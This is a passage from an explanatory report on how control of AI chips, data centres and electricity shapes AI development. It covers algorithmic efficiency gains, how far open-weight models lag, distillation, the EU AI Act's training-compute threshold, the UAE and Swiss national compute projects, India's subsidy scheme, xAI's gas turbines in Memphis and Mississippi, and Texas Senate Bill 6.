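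Earlier research had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. To look for the unexplained part, the team trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extending the trend to about 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching to an early kind of Transformer gave a gain of 352 times. A better balance between model size and amount of data multiplied this by 3.7, a gain that also grows with scale, and everything else multiplied it by a further 2.6. The total is about 3,360 times, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

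If that is right, a university with a few dozen chips has gained far less from a decade of research than OpenAI has. DeepSeek's runs are large enough to get most of the benefit, so the finding is little help to someone hoping to hold back a well-funded rival. It also means that part of what looks like progress in methods is really growth in compute, so stopping that growth would slow the apparent progress in methods too.

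The evidence is limited at the relevant scale. The team extended the trend to more than 10,000 times the compute used in its largest experiments, and it did not test data or reasoning methods. Epoch AI finds the result suggestive and also notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

People also dispute whether finding new methods takes a lot of compute. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas can also look bad at small scale but work well at large scale, and a developer without a large cluster would discard them. If such cases are common, chip owners influence how fast anyone finds new methods as well as who can use them.

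DeepSeek is some evidence on the other side, because it developed several important methods with far fewer chips than its American competitors. Its constraints may have helped, since a company with plenty of fast connections between chips has little reason to write software for slow ones. Improvements in data may also need fewer large experiments. Economists have not settled how well researchers can substitute for research compute. Tadepalli cites some estimates in which each can replace the other fairly well, and others in which more of one is useless without more of the other.

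The dispute becomes more important as AI does more of the research. Tadepalli modelled whether AI researchers could make progress accelerate by itself without additional chips, and they did so in 49% of his simulations. If that happened, a developer could build much stronger systems on the chips it had, even if an owner refused every request for new ones. But his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is what the dispute is about. He doesn't treat the 49% as a forecast, and it shouldn't be read as one.

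### How far open-weight models trail

The delay before a capability spreads is easiest to observe in open-weight models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. Epoch's earlier figure, in *Open weights vs closed weights models*, was three months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026, from a different set of benchmark scores, that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*, DeepSeek estimated in April that V4 was three to six months behind the leaders.

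The gap is wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to what users experience. The comparison also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, in January 2025.

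All of these lags are shorter than compute alone would predict. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and g is 3, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A follower with the same methods and a sixteenth of the compute would then be ln(16)/ln(12) ≈ 1.1 years behind. The Institute for Progress estimated a roughly sixteenfold gap in training compute between the United States and China, yet the best Chinese models trailed by only about half that time. National totals are a poor guide to any single training run, and g may be higher than 3. But followers can also catch up by a method that needs few chips of their own.

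### Distillation

Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to produce training material for another, the student. The teacher can supply worked answers to exactly the questions the student should learn, whereas ordinary text contains a lot that is irrelevant or wrong. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and needed 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek trained V3 to reason partly by distillation from its own R1 models.

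The teacher model can also belong to another company. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of extracting capabilities from their models without permission, and Anthropic reported that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, that would be 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V4. At the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6 in April 2026, the answers would have cost about $325,000. The answer length is a guess, but even answers ten times as long would have cost little for a company like MiniMax.

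Distillation therefore depends on access to a model more than on owning chips. The teacher model's developer is best placed to stop it, because it can check customers' identities, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. To the owners of the chips involved, running the teacher looks like ordinary inference and training the student looks like ordinary training. If the teacher is an open-weight model, its developer cannot cut off access, because users can run their own copies.

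Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce, but a student model does not normally surpass its teacher without further training of another kind. A developer that relies on distillation therefore stays behind the one that paid for the large training run. It is also unclear how much of China's progress distillation explains. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which might be a sign of distillation, but it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web. DeepSeek's published methods are real advances, and American developers can use them too.

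### Laws that count training FLOP

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

V3's training compute is about a third of that limit. V4-Pro's, at 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, is just under it, but this figure is an underestimate because it leaves out post-training and counts only 32 trillion tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used. About 6% more compute would put the model over the limit. GPT-4, which is much weaker and more than three years old, is at twice the limit.

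The Act counts compute cumulatively. Its preamble includes all work meant to improve a model before release, and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting a run across several clouds or doing it in stages. But the preamble does not mention the experiments that came before the final run, or the training of a teacher model whose answers the new model learned from. A student model can thus have a small total because someone else has already used the large amount of compute needed to train its teacher.

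The duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Owning the chips does not by itself create any duties. This is because the developer knows the number of weights and tokens and can test or retrain the model, while the chip owner has at most its billing records.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The law requires it to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but it isn't obvious which way the threshold should move. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall g-fold each year. After two years it would be at 1.1 × 10²⁴ if g is 3 and at 10²³ if g is 10, and would catch many small developers. To keep singling out the leaders, it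 would have to rise with the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts their growth at about fivefold a year, which would take the threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years.

Training compute doesn't always track capability, even within one company. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. The Act allows for such cases by letting the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold on other grounds, such as test results or number of users, and by letting a provider above the threshold argue that its model does not pose the risks. As training becomes more efficient, regulators will probably have to rely more on these individual decisions, which take longer than counting FLOP and are easier to dispute.

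## Data centres on a state's own soil: the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland

The EU can impose duties on AI developers because they want to sell to Europeans, and the United States can because many of them are American. Most countries have neither advantage. But any state can regulate a data centre inside its borders and send inspectors or police to enforce the law. Many governments have concluded that they need AI chips at home. The United Arab Emirates is hosting a huge campus with American partners, and Switzerland trained its own model on a public supercomputer.

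### Which countries have chips to regulate

Enforcing a law on machines in another country is hard, because that country may object. As Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, this gives states that host compute an advantage over states that don't. A host could, for example, require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before allowing training at a local data centre.

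To find out which countries could do this, they listed every place where six large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) offered computing in October 2023. They then checked which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent there, and interviewed ten experts. They found 187 "cloud regions" (groups of connected data centres near a particular city) in 39 countries, but only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22.

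| Group | Countries | Best chips on offer | What the host could regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17, including the US and China | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | Training and running models |
| Compute South | 13 | V100 (2017) | Mainly running models |
| Compute Desert | All others | None | Neither |

Only nine regions offered the H100, the best chip of the time. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

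The census counted cloud regions, so a region with a few dozen chips counted as much as one with thousands. It also left out Google's TPUs, private clusters and government supercomputers. It placed the UAE in the Compute Desert, with no AI chips in any of the country's three cloud regions. It placed Switzerland in the Compute South because of a single region with V100s, although a year later Switzerland opened a public machine with more than 10,000 much newer chips. The map is now badly out of date, but the distinction between hosting training and hosting only inference is still useful.

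Better data wouldn't fix one weakness in the territorial argument, which is that developers told to submit to an audit can train somewhere else. Lehdonvirta and colleagues themselves attribute the American lead partly to how easily developers abroad could send their training to American data centres without losing much performance. A host country can deny a developer only the chips on its own soil, and for most countries that leaves U, the compute available elsewhere, almost unchanged.

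Inference ties a company to a place more closely than training does. A voice assistant is annoying to use if its server is too far away, and some public bodies are not allowed to send their data abroad. A host state therefore probably has more say over which models run locally than over which models are trained.

Foreign law can also reach a data centre through the company that runs it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. In their 2025 paper *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the same three researchers ask where a data centre is, which country its provider comes from, and who makes its chips. A country can have data centres on its own soil and still depend on foreign providers and chips. Reliance on foreign providers is common. According to Oxford group figures that The New York Times published in June 2025,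 American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI.

### Who supplies the Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the UAE's leaders announced the UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025. It is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, more than twice the power of all the data centres OpenAI used at the end of that year. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Cabral (2026) reported in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* that the estimated cost had risen by half since spring 2025.

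| What the campus needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Land | Abu Dhabi |
| Electricity | State-backed Emirati companies, from nuclear, solar and gas |
| Construction | G42, an Emirati AI company |
| Chips | Nvidia |
| Network security | Cisco |
| Operation of Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Permission to import the chips | The US Commerce Department |

The table follows the plan described in Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*, which also names SoftBank as a partner. G42 is formally a private company, but Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. Emirati money is also invested in the American Stargate project, through MGX.

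Electricity is a large part of what the UAE contributes. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

In the preliminary deal of 2025, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get about 100,000 of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest. The research firm TrendForce estimated that a server with 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate 500,000 chips need

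500,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kW ≈ 970 megawatts,

so a year's imports would roughly fill Stargate UAE. An Emirati company would have had a fifth of the chips in a project on Emirati land.

### The conditions on the chips

The UAE made concessions before it received any of these chips. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Critics in Washington still feared that Chinese companies would obtain or rent the chips.

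The Commerce Department gave G42 its first large approval in November 2025. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s if it met strict security and reporting requirements. By TrendForce's figure, those chips would draw about 68 megawatts, about a third of the first 200 megawatts planned for Stargate UAE.

The United States considerably relaxed its terms for exporting advanced chips to the UAE in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that keeps the licence requirement but exempts buyers on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, but their approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI,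 Oracle and xAI as the approved American companies, which leaves out Anthropic.

G42 and its cloud business, Core42, have only temporary approval. By 6 April 2027 they must either become American companies or apply to stay on the list. If they apply, US officials will consider their compliance record and American security interests. According to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 would become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. The UAE's main AI company may give up its nationality to keep its supply of chips. If it does, the campus will still be on Emirati soil, but its builder will be subject to American law as a domestic company.

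The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are approved. BIS can therefore influence who uses the chips as well as who buys them, though it is less clear whether a company that only rents computing time counts as an end user. The separate American rule of November 2026 deals with Chinese tenants.

The UAE seems to have won the better terms through what it did outside AI. It had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran in support of the United States, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. It had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoun and others had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest, but the White House denied that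 it was one. Few other countries could offer so much, so the UAE's success is a poor guide to what an ordinary host country could negotiate.

### Missiles and a new plan

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

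Iran doesn't own these chips, sell them or regulate them, but it took data centres out of service. Concentrating chips in one place makes them easier for a government to inspect and also easier for an enemy to hit. Six people told Reuters the UAE was revising its plans, and four of them said it would probably spread the later phases across the country instead of building one campus. Officials were considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

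None of the campus was running in September, and accounts differ on how much would open in 2026. The Reuters report in The Straits Times gives the figure as 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, while Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that officials expected 500 megawatts of the campus by the end of the year. These figures are 4% and 10% of the planned 5 gigawatts. An executive at a state AI company said work had never stopped during the war, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished.

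Some OpenAI models already run in the United Arab Emirates. Under agreements signed in November, the Abu Dhabi government and the oil company ADNOC will use them on chips in Emirati data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). The first government pilot, at the agency that handles food imports, was already working.

### What the UAE can decide

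The Emirati state has a strong power to deny, because it controls the land and the electricity, and a member of the ruling family controls the builder. It could stop the campus immediately. It could also seize the machines and any weights stored on them, though encryption might keep it from reading the weights. But the United States could then stop further deliveries, and the UAE would be left with chips it couldn't replace and without the American protection it has just fought to keep.

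OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE. None of the announced terms lets the UAE choose which models OpenAI trains there or what data it trains them on. The UAE could pass a law requiring audits before training, as the Oxford researchers suggest, but OpenAI could then train in Texas, where it has much more capacity, and use Abu Dhabi only for inference.

Inference may be the cluster's main purpose. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the completed cluster would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. The Abu Dhabi government decides what it uses those models for. In the food-import project, they help check applications against regulations, and officials make the final decision. But OpenAI made the model, so using it means accepting OpenAI's choices about how it was trained.

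The UAE has more freedom with G42's own chips and with any that government agencies import, and it has people who know how to use them. Cabral mentions two Emirati models: Jais, an Arabic and English model from Core42, and K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Neither depended on the new campus. G42 and its partners trained the first version of Jais in 2023 on a supercomputer in California that the American chip company Cerebras built. The machine's location mattered little. The UAE got the model it wanted because an Emirati company paid for the machine and Emirati institutions employed the researchers.

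### Switzerland's public supercomputer

Switzerland's Alps supercomputer belongs to a public institution, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which is part of the university ETH Zurich. It has about 10,750 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI processor of the same generation as the H100. In September 2025 the centre, ETH Zurich and another federal university, EPFL, released Apertus, an open-weight model they had trained on Alps. The machine's owner and operator and the model's developers were all part of the same public system, so they did not need an outside owner's permission to use the chips.

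Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Its technical report says the developers used up to 4,096 chips at a time and about 6 million chip-hours for the larger model, which would be 61 days with all 4,096 running. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Unlike DeepSeek's V3, Apertus uses all its weights on every token, so the formula from the DeepSeek section gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

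Six million chip-hours at 30% of the chip's rated speed come to 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly the same. The total is about a third of the estimate for GPT-4 and is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The universities used their freedom to set unusual rules for the training data. They used only openly available text and excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling. If a site opted out in 2025, they also removed its text from copies of the web made years earlier. They filtered out personal information and toxic material. The text covered more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40% of it was not in English.

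The Apertus team also changed the training to stop the model from memorising text. A language model normally learns from its error on every token, but the team left a small share of tokens out of the calculation, always the same ones in a given passage. The model never learns to predict those tokens in that passage, so it tends to make mistakes when reproducing it. The team published its data-processing code and training methods along with the weights, so outsiders can check much more than they can with a model from OpenAI or even DeepSeek.

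Apertus did well against older open models but badly against the best models of its day. According to the figures published with its weights, it averaged 67.5% on six tests of general language understanding. Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 67.3% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 averaged 69.8%; both were of similar size and about a year older. Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming, and it lacked the long reasoning that made GPT-5, released a month earlier, much stronger.

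A lack of chips explains only part of this. Nine months earlier, DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, with less than half as many chip-hours. V3's mixture-of-experts design saved compute, and DeepSeek already had a reasoning model for V3 to learn from and didn't apply the Swiss rules to its data. The Swiss team was also trying to serve small languages and produce a model that others could inspect, neither of which does much to raise test scores. Still, the comparison suggests that, for building a general-purpose model, Switzerland lacked methods and experience more than compute.

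Scale would become the tighter limit if Switzerland tried to catch up with the leaders. The whole Alps supercomputer could train GPT-4 in about 73 days, but weather forecasters and scientists need it too. At the end of 2025, Google owned well over 400 times as much AI compute as Alps has.

Switzerland also imports all of these chips. The United States' AI Diffusion framework would have limited how many advanced chips Switzerland could buy, because it left the country out of the group of close allies with unrestricted access. The United States withdrew the framework before companies had to comply. It wouldn't have affected Apertus, because Alps was already running, but it could have limited the size of the next Swiss supercomputer. Swiss voters and courts would have had no say in that limit.

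### India chooses the developer

India's government can influence what gets built without owning the chips. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, private data-centre companies buy chips and offer them through a common pool. The government pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users. By late 2025 the pool had about 38,000 chips, at an average price to users of less than a dollar an hour.

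In April 2025 India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI from 67 applicants to build a large Indian language model from scratch. Sarvam was to get 4,096 H100 chips for six months. Running all of them throughout would amount to about 17.7 million chip-hours, nearly three times what Apertus took. The government has since selected several other developers.

Here the state decides who may build and can set broad conditions, such as support for Indian languages. Sarvam's engineers still choose the data, design and training method. The subsidy gives the government influence over developers that couldn't otherwise afford so many chips, but hardly any over a company that can rent them at full price. The arrangement is cheaper than building a public supercomputer, and it lets the government support several developers and stop paying for those that fail. But the government depends on the data-centre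 companies to keep their chips in the pool when other customers offer more.

### Does national compute buy independence?

Critics of national compute say that it gives a state data centres on its own soil but does not make it independent. The Abu Dhabi campus fits this description. An Emirati government that fell out with Washington could lose its chip deliveries, its operators and the models its offices rely on, however much it had spent on land and power stations. Lehdonvirta and colleagues add that many governments' projects are too small to challenge the big cloud companies, and that in practice many rely on infrastructure those companies own. One exception they give is LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland with 11,912 chips from AMD. LUMI shows that a public buyer can avoid Nvidia, though AMD is also an American company.

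The criticism is weaker for Switzerland. Washington can block sales of new chips to Switzerland, but the chips in the Alps supercomputer will keep working for years, and Swiss institutions decide how to use them. Nobody can withdraw the Apertus model. Public ownership therefore gives Switzerland real independence, but only while the machine remains useful and only for models small enough to train on it. Switzerland would lose even this independence if the United States one day required chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence.

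A state with this independence may still have little reason to train a general-purpose model. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, and a country could download one for free that was far better than anything it could train on a machine like Alps. National training makes more sense for neglected languages, for data that can't leave the country, or for keeping researchers who know how to build these systems. It also protects the state if companies stop publishing their weights.

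The case for owning some chips for inference is stronger, because inference takes so few. A ministry with a few dozen chips and a downloaded model can keep its services running after a quarrel with a foreign supplier. Abu Dhabi's officials couldn't keep GPT running after a quarrel with OpenAI unless the company gave them the weights, even though the chips that run it are in the UAE.

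## Electricity as a limit on chip owners: Memphis and Texas

Chip owners earn nothing from chips they can't power, so whoever controls the electricity has some hold over them. The UAE attracted American chips partly by offering electricity, which chip owners in the United States have struggled to get quickly enough. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI installed its own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the state's grid operator cut power to large data centres in an emergency.

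### What a missing gigawatt costs

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres had at the end of three successive years. Epoch AI estimated how many chips that power could run:

| End of | Power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 |

These figures cover the whole site. According to Epoch AI, the chips' rated power is only about half of the total in a typical data centre, and the servers, the network and the building use the rest. Epoch worked out the number of chips from the power, so the 1.1 kilowatts is not an independent measurement. But Epoch also estimated the number of chips separately from OpenAI's spending, and that estimate, 1.64 million H100-equivalents, gives a similar figure of about 1.2 kilowatts.

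At the end-of-2025 rate, one gigawatt runs

1,743,000 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 917,000 H100-equivalents.

Training GPT-4 would take 20,000 H100s 39 days. A gigawatt of H100s could do the same computing in about 20 hours, so a developer whose gigawatt of power arrives a month late loses enough computing for 35 such training runs. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed in estimating its own costs, the idle chips would have earned $44 million a day. The owner has already paid for them, and they lose value as better chips come out.

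Newer chips use more power each but do more computation per watt. SpaceX, xAI's owner, plans to add at least 220,000 GB300 chips and over 400 megawatts to its second Memphis data centre, according to the prospectus quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). That is about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, compared with 1.4 for the older chips at Colossus 1. But a B300, from the same generation as the GB300, rates more than three times as high as an H100 on the measure used in American export rules. An owner who can't get more power can therefore still get more compute by replacing old chips, and may have reason to unplug chips that still work.

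Microsoft's Satya Nadella said on a podcast in autumn 2025 that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. He said he was short of "warm shells" (finished buildings with power), not chips.

Power was still a limit in late 2026, but it was no longer clearly the main one. The International Energy Agency projected in November that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double their current use, if governments kept to their stated policies. That is an average of 114 gigawatts. AI accounts for about three quarters of the projected increase. The agency thought that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment were holding back growth, but it also named shortages of memory and chip packaging. It expected that some planned projects would never be built, because those in places such as Texas and Northern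 Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support.

### How xAI got its power in Memphis

xAI took only 19 days to set up the computers for Colossus 1, but when the site opened in July 2024 it had just 8 megawatts from the grid, according to Tom's Hardware. Experts thought that running all 100,000 chips would take 155 megawatts. At that rate, 8 megawatts could run about 5,000 of them. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), raised the supply to 50 megawatts over the summer, enough for about 32,000.

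xAI asked the utility for another 300 megawatts in two equal steps. MLGW buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, and the two first had to study what the extra demand would do to the grid. For the first 150 megawatts, xAI paid for a new substation and for upgrades to the transmission system, MLGW reported. TVA's board approved the supply in November 2024. Two months later the power had still not arrived, and the utility's chief told Fortune (2025) that it was uncertain "when or if" the second 150 megawatts would come online.

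xAI filled the gap with gas turbines, which burn gas to drive a generator and can arrive on trailers. It installed 35 at Colossus 1 without permits, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). County officials maintained that these turbines needed no permit, although the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long held that they did, as Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 still on the site.

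xAI planned from the start to generate its own power for its second data centre, Colossus 2. The data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which has a different regulator. On 29 July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality agreed that the turbines would not need air permits if each stayed on its trailer and was removed within twelve months. xAI began installing them three days later.

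The site had 18 turbines by the end of October 2025 and 27 by the following February, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). By mid-July 2026 it had 69, all listed in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, a settlement between the state and xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech. Together, the 69 turbines are rated at about 1,776 megawatts and expected to produce about 1,700 in local conditions. If they all ran at once, they could supply nearly enough power for all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

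### The dispute over the turbines

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, arguing that the turbines together form one large power plant, which needs a permit before construction. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, estimates in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the 27 turbines named in the suit could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, half a mile from the nearest homes. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog, and the Memphis area already fails to meet federal smog standards. Other residents have sued over the noise, which they describe as nearly constant. They say they have lost sleep and their homes have lost value, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

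xAI replied that it had relied on the state's advice that the turbines were mobile and temporary. It also told the court that switching them off would force its operations to "precipitously shut down", according to IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'*. In SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*, the company says that monitoring shows local air quality still meets or exceeds federal standards, and that it is spending millions of dollars on sound walls and quieter equipment.

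The EPA stated in January 2026 that turbines like these need permits. Mississippi regulators disagreed in their July order, stating that running the turbines without permits did not break the state's rules. The order bans any further temporary turbines and sets a deadline for each existing one to stop. Eleven had to stop by the end of August 2026, another 16 are due to stop in December, and the last 42 between March and July 2027. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the order allowed "illegal air pollution into communities" for another year.

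The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and in June asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it threatened national security. A Pentagon official said the military used versions of xAI's Grok model for targeting and intelligence, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. Judge Debra Brown rejected the request on 19 October and wrote that she did not consider the security concerns relevant.

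On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that Mississippi's opinion did not bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). A month later the government asked for permission to appeal the October decision against it (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The ruling lets the case continue but does not order xAI to switch anything off.

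So far, installing turbines first and arguing about permits later has worked for xAI. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. The turbines can generate 495 megawatts, enough to run about 454,000 H100-equivalents, which are worth $22 million a day at $2 an hour each. A company that compared these amounts would rather pay the fine than wait for the grid. A court order to stop the turbines would be a much stronger threat, because it would leave chips idle.

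### What an owner still needs for its own power plant

A data centre that generates all its own electricity doesn't have to wait for a utility to study its request, strengthen power lines and build a substation. It also avoids conditions on its supply, such as TVA's requirement that xAI develop a plan for using less electricity when demand on the grid was highest.

A chip owner that generates its own electricity needs gas, turbines and permits instead of a grid connection. At Colossus 1, xAI used an existing gas main and paid for a larger connection to it. A site far from a large pipeline would have to wait for someone to build one.

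Turbines are also hard to get. In March 2026 Mississippi gave xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, totaling 1.2 gigawatts. Supply-chain problems then delayed construction, so the state's order let 13 temporary turbines stay past their twelve months. To speed things up, SpaceX has started making turbine blades itself (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*), which few chip owners could do.

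The permit for the permanent plant took about seven months. The NAACP and other groups have appealed it because it doesn't require xAI to offset the plant's pollution with cuts elsewhere. They also say that state officials admitted to basing the timetable on xAI's schedule (NAACP). If the appeal succeeds, xAI could lose the plant meant to replace the temporary turbines. Even with that plant, the site will have about 500 megawatts less generating capacity in July 2027 than the 69 temporary turbines could provide, so SpaceX will need another source if it wants that much power.

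### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas wants data centres without blackouts. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 on 20 June 2025, according to Bracewell (2025). The law applies in the area covered by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid.

The law's connection rules cover any site that requests a new or larger connection and would then draw more than 75 megawatts in total. Seventy-five megawatts can power about 69,000 H100-equivalents. State regulators may lower the threshold. The customer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, prove that it has rights to the land and make a financial commitment towards the power lines it needs. It must also disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to drop this one. Developers often apply in several places and build in only one, which makes it hard for a grid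 operator to know how much demand is real.

The text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains three ways of cutting a site's demand:

- **Compulsory cuts.** If ERCOT has so little power that it must start disconnecting customers, utilities can cut the supply to large sites too. This covers sites that connect to the high-voltage grid after 2025, except certain critical industrial and gas facilities. The equipment for doing it must be in place before the site connects.
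- **Orders to use backup power.** Some sites above the threshold have generators that can meet at least half of their demand but can't export to the grid. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may have such a site told to run its generators or use less power.
- **Paid cuts.** ERCOT must set up a scheme that pays sites of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand when it expects an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. Sites that already cut their use when prices rise can't take part.

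A site with backup generators may thus have to leave the grid earlier in an emergency than one without them, but its chips can keep running. However, the law does not excuse anyone from pollution limits. If a site's air permit allows its generators to run for only a few hours a year, it may have to switch off its chips once it has used up those hours.

For most owners, occasional power cuts matter much less than a slow grid connection. A data centre that lost power for 50 hours a year would lose 0.6% of its compute. Waiting one more year to connect would lose it a full year of compute, about 175 times as much. A training run can restart from the last saved copy of the weights, so a planned pause wastes little work. Inference is harder to interrupt because users want answers immediately, and the operator would have to send their requests to another site or reject them.

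The law also makes it harder to avoid the grid through a private deal with an existing power station. If a large new customer wants to take power directly from a station that already serves the grid, ERCOT has 120 days to study the effects. State regulators then have 60 days to approve the deal, reject it or attach conditions, such as making the customer cut its demand during emergencies. If they miss the deadline, the deal goes ahead. Most of these rules don't apply to a site that builds its own plant, as xAI did, and never connects to the grid.

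### Federal pressure for faster connections

The federal government has mainly pushed for data centres to get power sooner. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sent orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority, which cover California, New England, New York and large parts of the rest of the country. Each had 60 days to justify its rules for connecting large users or propose better ones. FERC asked them to address slow connection studies, the risk that other customers will pay for data centres' power lines, and large users located at power plants. It also asked for new kinds of service for customers who can use less power when the grid is short.

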